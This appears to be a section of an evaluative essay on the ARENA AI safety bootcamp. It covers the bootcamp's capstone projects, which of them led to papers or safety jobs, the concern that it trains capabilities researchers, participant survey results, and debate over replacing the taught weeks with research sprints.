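*Scalable And Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks For Language Models Via Persona Modulation* (Pour, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) very probably grew out of the ARENA 2.0 capstone on persona attacks. O'Rourke and McDougall named Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Stephen Casper as the capstone's mentors, and both are among the paper's six authors. The paper was meant to show that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 were not robust to misuse. ML Anthology's page of one coauthor's publications, *Shah, Rusheb*, lists it as a workshop paper at NeurIPS 2023, a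 major machine learning conference.

Workshops are usually less selective than the main conference, but this is still a good outcome for a project that began in a bootcamp. The work took much longer than a week, though. The team announced the paper on 7 November 2023, more than four months after ARENA 2.0 ended. It is unclear how many of the four non-mentor authors had taken part in the bootcamp.

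None of the other known capstones seems to have grown into a paper, although teams may have published work without mentioning ARENA. But a project can be useful to others without becoming a paper. For example, a team at another bootcamp repeated and extended Kutasov and Steinberg's experiment on check in ChessGPT.

Marat Subkhankulov, one of the two people who wrote the MELBO capstone, later co-wrote a paper on a different subject, removing LayerNorm from transformers. ICLR, another major machine learning conference, accepted it for 2026. LayerNorm is a step that rescales a model's activations. The amount of rescaling depends on all the activations at that point, so researchers cannot simply add up what each part of the model contributed to the output. The paper's method removes the step by training an existing model a little further.

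Subkhankulov's capstone was about steering vectors, so the paper was not a direct continuation of it. Both projects involved working with the internals of a language model, and the capstone was probably good practice for the paper. But ARENA had picked 33 people from about 350 applicants for that edition, and someone that selective a program accepted might well have published at a conference anyway.

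### Jobs

Joseph Bloom is the clearest example of a capstone author who went on to a job in AI safety. He was at the UK's AI Security Institute by 2025. Soroush Pour, a coauthor of the persona paper, runs Harmony Intelligence, which tests AI systems for catastrophic risks. In *Third-Party Evals*, Pour (2024) described the company as a year old in October 2024, so he must have co-founded it around when the persona paper came out. He may have joined the persona project from outside ARENA.

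For whole cohorts, the best information is a survey that ARENA runs on the last day. It includes a question about participants' career plans.

| Edition | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety job within four months | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | not reported | 24 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8 | not reported | 19 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 23 |
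| 7.0 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 24 or 25 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 |

The columns overlap slightly for 6.0. Altogether, 22 participants had a confirmed job, but this is weak evidence of what the programme achieved, because at least half of them had their offers before it began. ARENA noted that most of the eight in 5.0 already held offers when they arrived, and that they came largely because the course would help them do those jobs better. All six in 8.0 also had their offers beforehand.

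The number of jobs participants get seems to depend heavily on whom ARENA admits. The 5.0 cohort included eight alignment researchers, while 6.0 had only one and 7.0 had three. In 8.0, eight people came from safety jobs or fellowships. Liza Tennant was evidently already an expert when she joined 5.0, since she gave that cohort a guest talk on reinforcement learning. By September 2025 she was a researcher at Google DeepMind.

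The hiring processes are slightly better evidence. ARENA counted at least two that participants in 6.0 had started as a result of the programme, plus one part-time role, followed by one process in 7.0 and two in 8.0. It called the two in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", meaning that they would not have happened otherwise, but neither person had been hired yet. ARENA attributed them to participants being based at ARENA and LISA, not to anything they had built there.

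ARENA does not credit any job to a capstone in its reports on 2.0 and 4.0 to 8.0. This is unsurprising, because participants fill in the survey on the day the capstone ends. A good project is more likely to help later, when an applicant can link to the write-up or talk about it in an interview.

O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the 2.0 participants after about six months and ask whether ARENA had helped them get their current position. They expected to wait even longer for a clear answer, since many participants were undergraduates. By the time of their report, OpenAI had hired one participant for its "DC Evals team", presumably to test for dangerous capabilities, and another had reached the final rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. ARENA's reports on 4.0 to 8.0 include no follow-up results for earlier cohorts.

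James Hindmarch, who has led the programme since 5.0, mentioned unpublished evidence in a comment on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. ARENA had looked at applicants close to the admission cut-off and found that attending affected what they did afterwards. This is a much better comparison than a survey of participants, because people just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. Hindmarch acknowledged that the effect might come from having ARENA on one's CV rather than from learning anything. The comparison also covers the whole five weeks, so it cannot isolate the effect of the capstone.

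### The worry about capabilities

The skills ARENA teaches are also useful for capabilities work, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful. One reader of ARENA's report on 2.0 commented that the organisers seemed to have trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers".

McDougall agreed that the report should have discussed this more. He replied that ARENA had selected strongly for people who already knew about alignment, and had encouraged them to spend time with the safety researchers in the same office. All the participants had chosen a capstone related to alignment, although this wasn't strictly compulsory, and nearly half were still working on some form of it. The participants' median estimate of their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety was over 70%, though McDougall warned that such estimates are not necessarily reliable.

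The reply was that people with good intentions might still end up in capabilities jobs they would rather not take, because safety jobs were scarcer, less stable and worse paid. Their first year after the course would also be a poor guide to where they would be after two or three years.

McDougall then pointed to the five full-time participants in ARENA 1.0, held about a year earlier. Between them, they had worked with the safety researcher Owain Evans, done interpretability research at EleutherAI, joined MATS and received funding for independent research, among other things. He said he would change his mind if later check-ins showed that a nontrivial fraction of alumni were working on capabilities, but he did not expect this.

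A participant from ARENA 2.0 said in the discussion that there was a good chance they would work in capabilities the following year. They would have preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had spent several months with little or no funding. They did not blame ARENA. They thought any programme that produces competent technical researchers will give some of them the skills for capabilities work, and that McDougall had taken reasonable steps to make alignment work more likely.

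This is one person, who may have eventually found a safety job, but the comment weakens the part of McDougall's reply that relied on capstones. A project on alignment suggests what somebody wants to work on, but it does not provide an income. The check-ins McDougall mentioned would be a fair test of his prediction, and more than three years later ARENA could learn a lot from them. It has not included any in its reports on later editions.

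### What participants thought of the week

Of the fifteen ARENA 2.0 participants who answered, nine strongly agreed that their capstone had prepared them for independent research, three agreed and three were neutral. Participants were even more positive about other parts of the programme. Fourteen of sixteen strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and thirteen strongly agreed that they had made valuable connections.

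Since 5.0, ARENA has asked participants to name their favourite part of the course and their most valuable gain.

| | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capstone was the favourite part | 8 of 28 | 5 of 27 | 4 of 29 | 3 of 26 (with careers) |
| An impressive capstone was among the most valuable gains | 1 of 23 | 3 of 26 | 2 of 29 | no such category |
| Programme was too short | 2 of 28 | 8 of 27 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 26 |

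The capstone's share of the favourites fell with each edition, from 29% to 12%, even with careers added in 8.0. But the numbers are small, and a standard test for a trend across the four editions gives a p-value of about 0.09. If nothing had changed, a trend at least this strong, in either direction, would appear about one time in eleven.

Even if the fall is real, the capstones may not have got worse. Each participant could choose only one favourite, so the capstone can lose votes when another part of the course improves. Interpretability, for instance, went from 8 votes in 6.0 to 15 in 7.0. ARENA has not published a separate rating of the capstone, which would show whether participants liked it less or liked something else more.

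Two other explanations fit the figures poorly. One is that the careers events distracted people from their projects, but ARENA introduced those events in 5.0, when the capstone was most popular. The other is that more experienced participants found a one-week project less exciting, but eleven people in 5.0 held a doctorate or were working towards one, compared with seven each in 6.0 and 7.0.

Very few people named the capstone as their most valuable gain, but ARENA labelled this category "Building an impressive Capstone Project", which describes the product more than the experience of making it. Four people in 5.0 mentioned being able to carry out a project quickly, and six mentioned confidence to take on technical safety work. Some of that probably came from the final week. One participant in 4.0 expected their capstone and the people they had met to be most valuable in the future, but the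 survey was taken on the last day, too early to tell whether they were right.

### Would more time help?

In 5.0, as many people found the programme too long as too short, but in 6.0, eight of the 27 wanted a longer programme and only one wanted a shorter one. The eight mainly said that interpretability deserved two weeks and that they would have liked more time for their capstones. Some participants in 7.0 suggested a longer research sprint, and several in 8.0 wanted to extend the capstone or other project work.

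These requests came from a minority of participants. Across the three editions, 19 of 82 thought the programme was too short, and not all of them mentioned the capstone. In 8.0, they wanted extra time more to review the material and catch up when they fell behind than to work on the capstone. A longer programme would cost more, since ARENA pays for housing and meals, and participants with jobs would need more leave. After 6.0, ARENA decided to keep the course at five weeks for the time being, and its plan for 9.0 still had a one-week capstone.

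Some participants in ARENA 4.0 wanted to continue their projects after the week ended. ARENA planned to support such teams and encourage them to write up their work, but there is little sign that it did, as its reports on 5.0 to 8.0 don't describe any such support.

ARENA's priorities may be part of the reason. After both 5.0 and 6.0, it wrote that it would rather spend its limited resources on other programmes that use its materials, and on people studying alone, than on "chasing marginal gains in the in-person programme". TAs may still have helped some teams informally.

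*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests a much more radical change, replacing the taught weeks with four research sprints. The first three would cover interpretability, evals, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the fourth, participants would choose their own subject or contribute to open-source software. They would study ARENA's exercises before applying, and the author, who now works as a research manager at MATS, suggests that people from programmes such as MATS could mentor them.

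The author mainly argues that the exercises leave out the hardest part of research. They are small and self-contained, and they come with tests that check participants' code. Researchers have to design their own experiments and decide what to do next without knowing whether there is a right answer.

The author also suspected that ARENA works mainly as a signal to other programmes. At least four people had gone on to competitive safety fellowships from ARBOx, the two-week Oxford bootcamp based on ARENA's course. The author thought they would have had a very good chance of getting in anyway, and questioned how much another three weeks could add.

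An alumnus who had since completed MATS largely agreed. They said that solving the exercises had not made them much better at research, and that they had gained more from the confidence, the people and the time at LISA. They added that coding agents can now handle many of the details the exercises teach. This point is stronger in late 2026 than it would have been when ARENA began, and participants in 8.0 asked for more teaching on working with such agents.

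Hindmarch liked the idea of research sprints, but as a separate programme. He thought a less structured course would probably need more help from TAs, and that people at an early stage need "high-quality and involved mentorship" to do research. He wrote that four weeks of sprints might well be more effective for people who had already finished the exercises, but that applicants would be hard to find because most people struggle to get through the exercises alone. He added that there were already many research programmes and fewer that taught the skills. He took the success of ARBOx alumni instead as evidence that a structured course makes people better applicants.

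The author replied that ARENA's participants are not at an early stage, and that most could do a solid sprint before they arrive. The capstones offer some support for both sides. Kutasov and Steinberg produced careful research in five days, but with Karvonen's help. Baroni and Baker, whose task was too big, named no mentor.

An organiser of ARBOx mostly agreed with Hindmarch and saw sprints as a next step after a taught course. When asked whether ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills, participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10. They were much less inclined to say it had a signalling benefit. This is some evidence that these courses are not mainly signals, but people may not be good judges of why a fellowship accepted them. The organiser said a six-month follow-up was under way.

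Four sprints would give participants four chances to choose a question, find out that it was too big and do better the following week. This would suit someone in Baroni and Baker's position, since much of what they learned was about how to divide up a problem. But the participants who wanted a longer capstone were asking for the chance to take one project further, and four sprints would not give any single project more time.

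A second week would probably improve many capstones, but it would rarely be enough for a paper, judging by the four months between ARENA 2.0 and the persona paper. Some weaknesses in the write-ups had little to do with time, such as the lack of simple comparisons in the MELBO and maze projects. A mentor who suggested those comparisons on Wednesday might have improved the results as much as another week would have.
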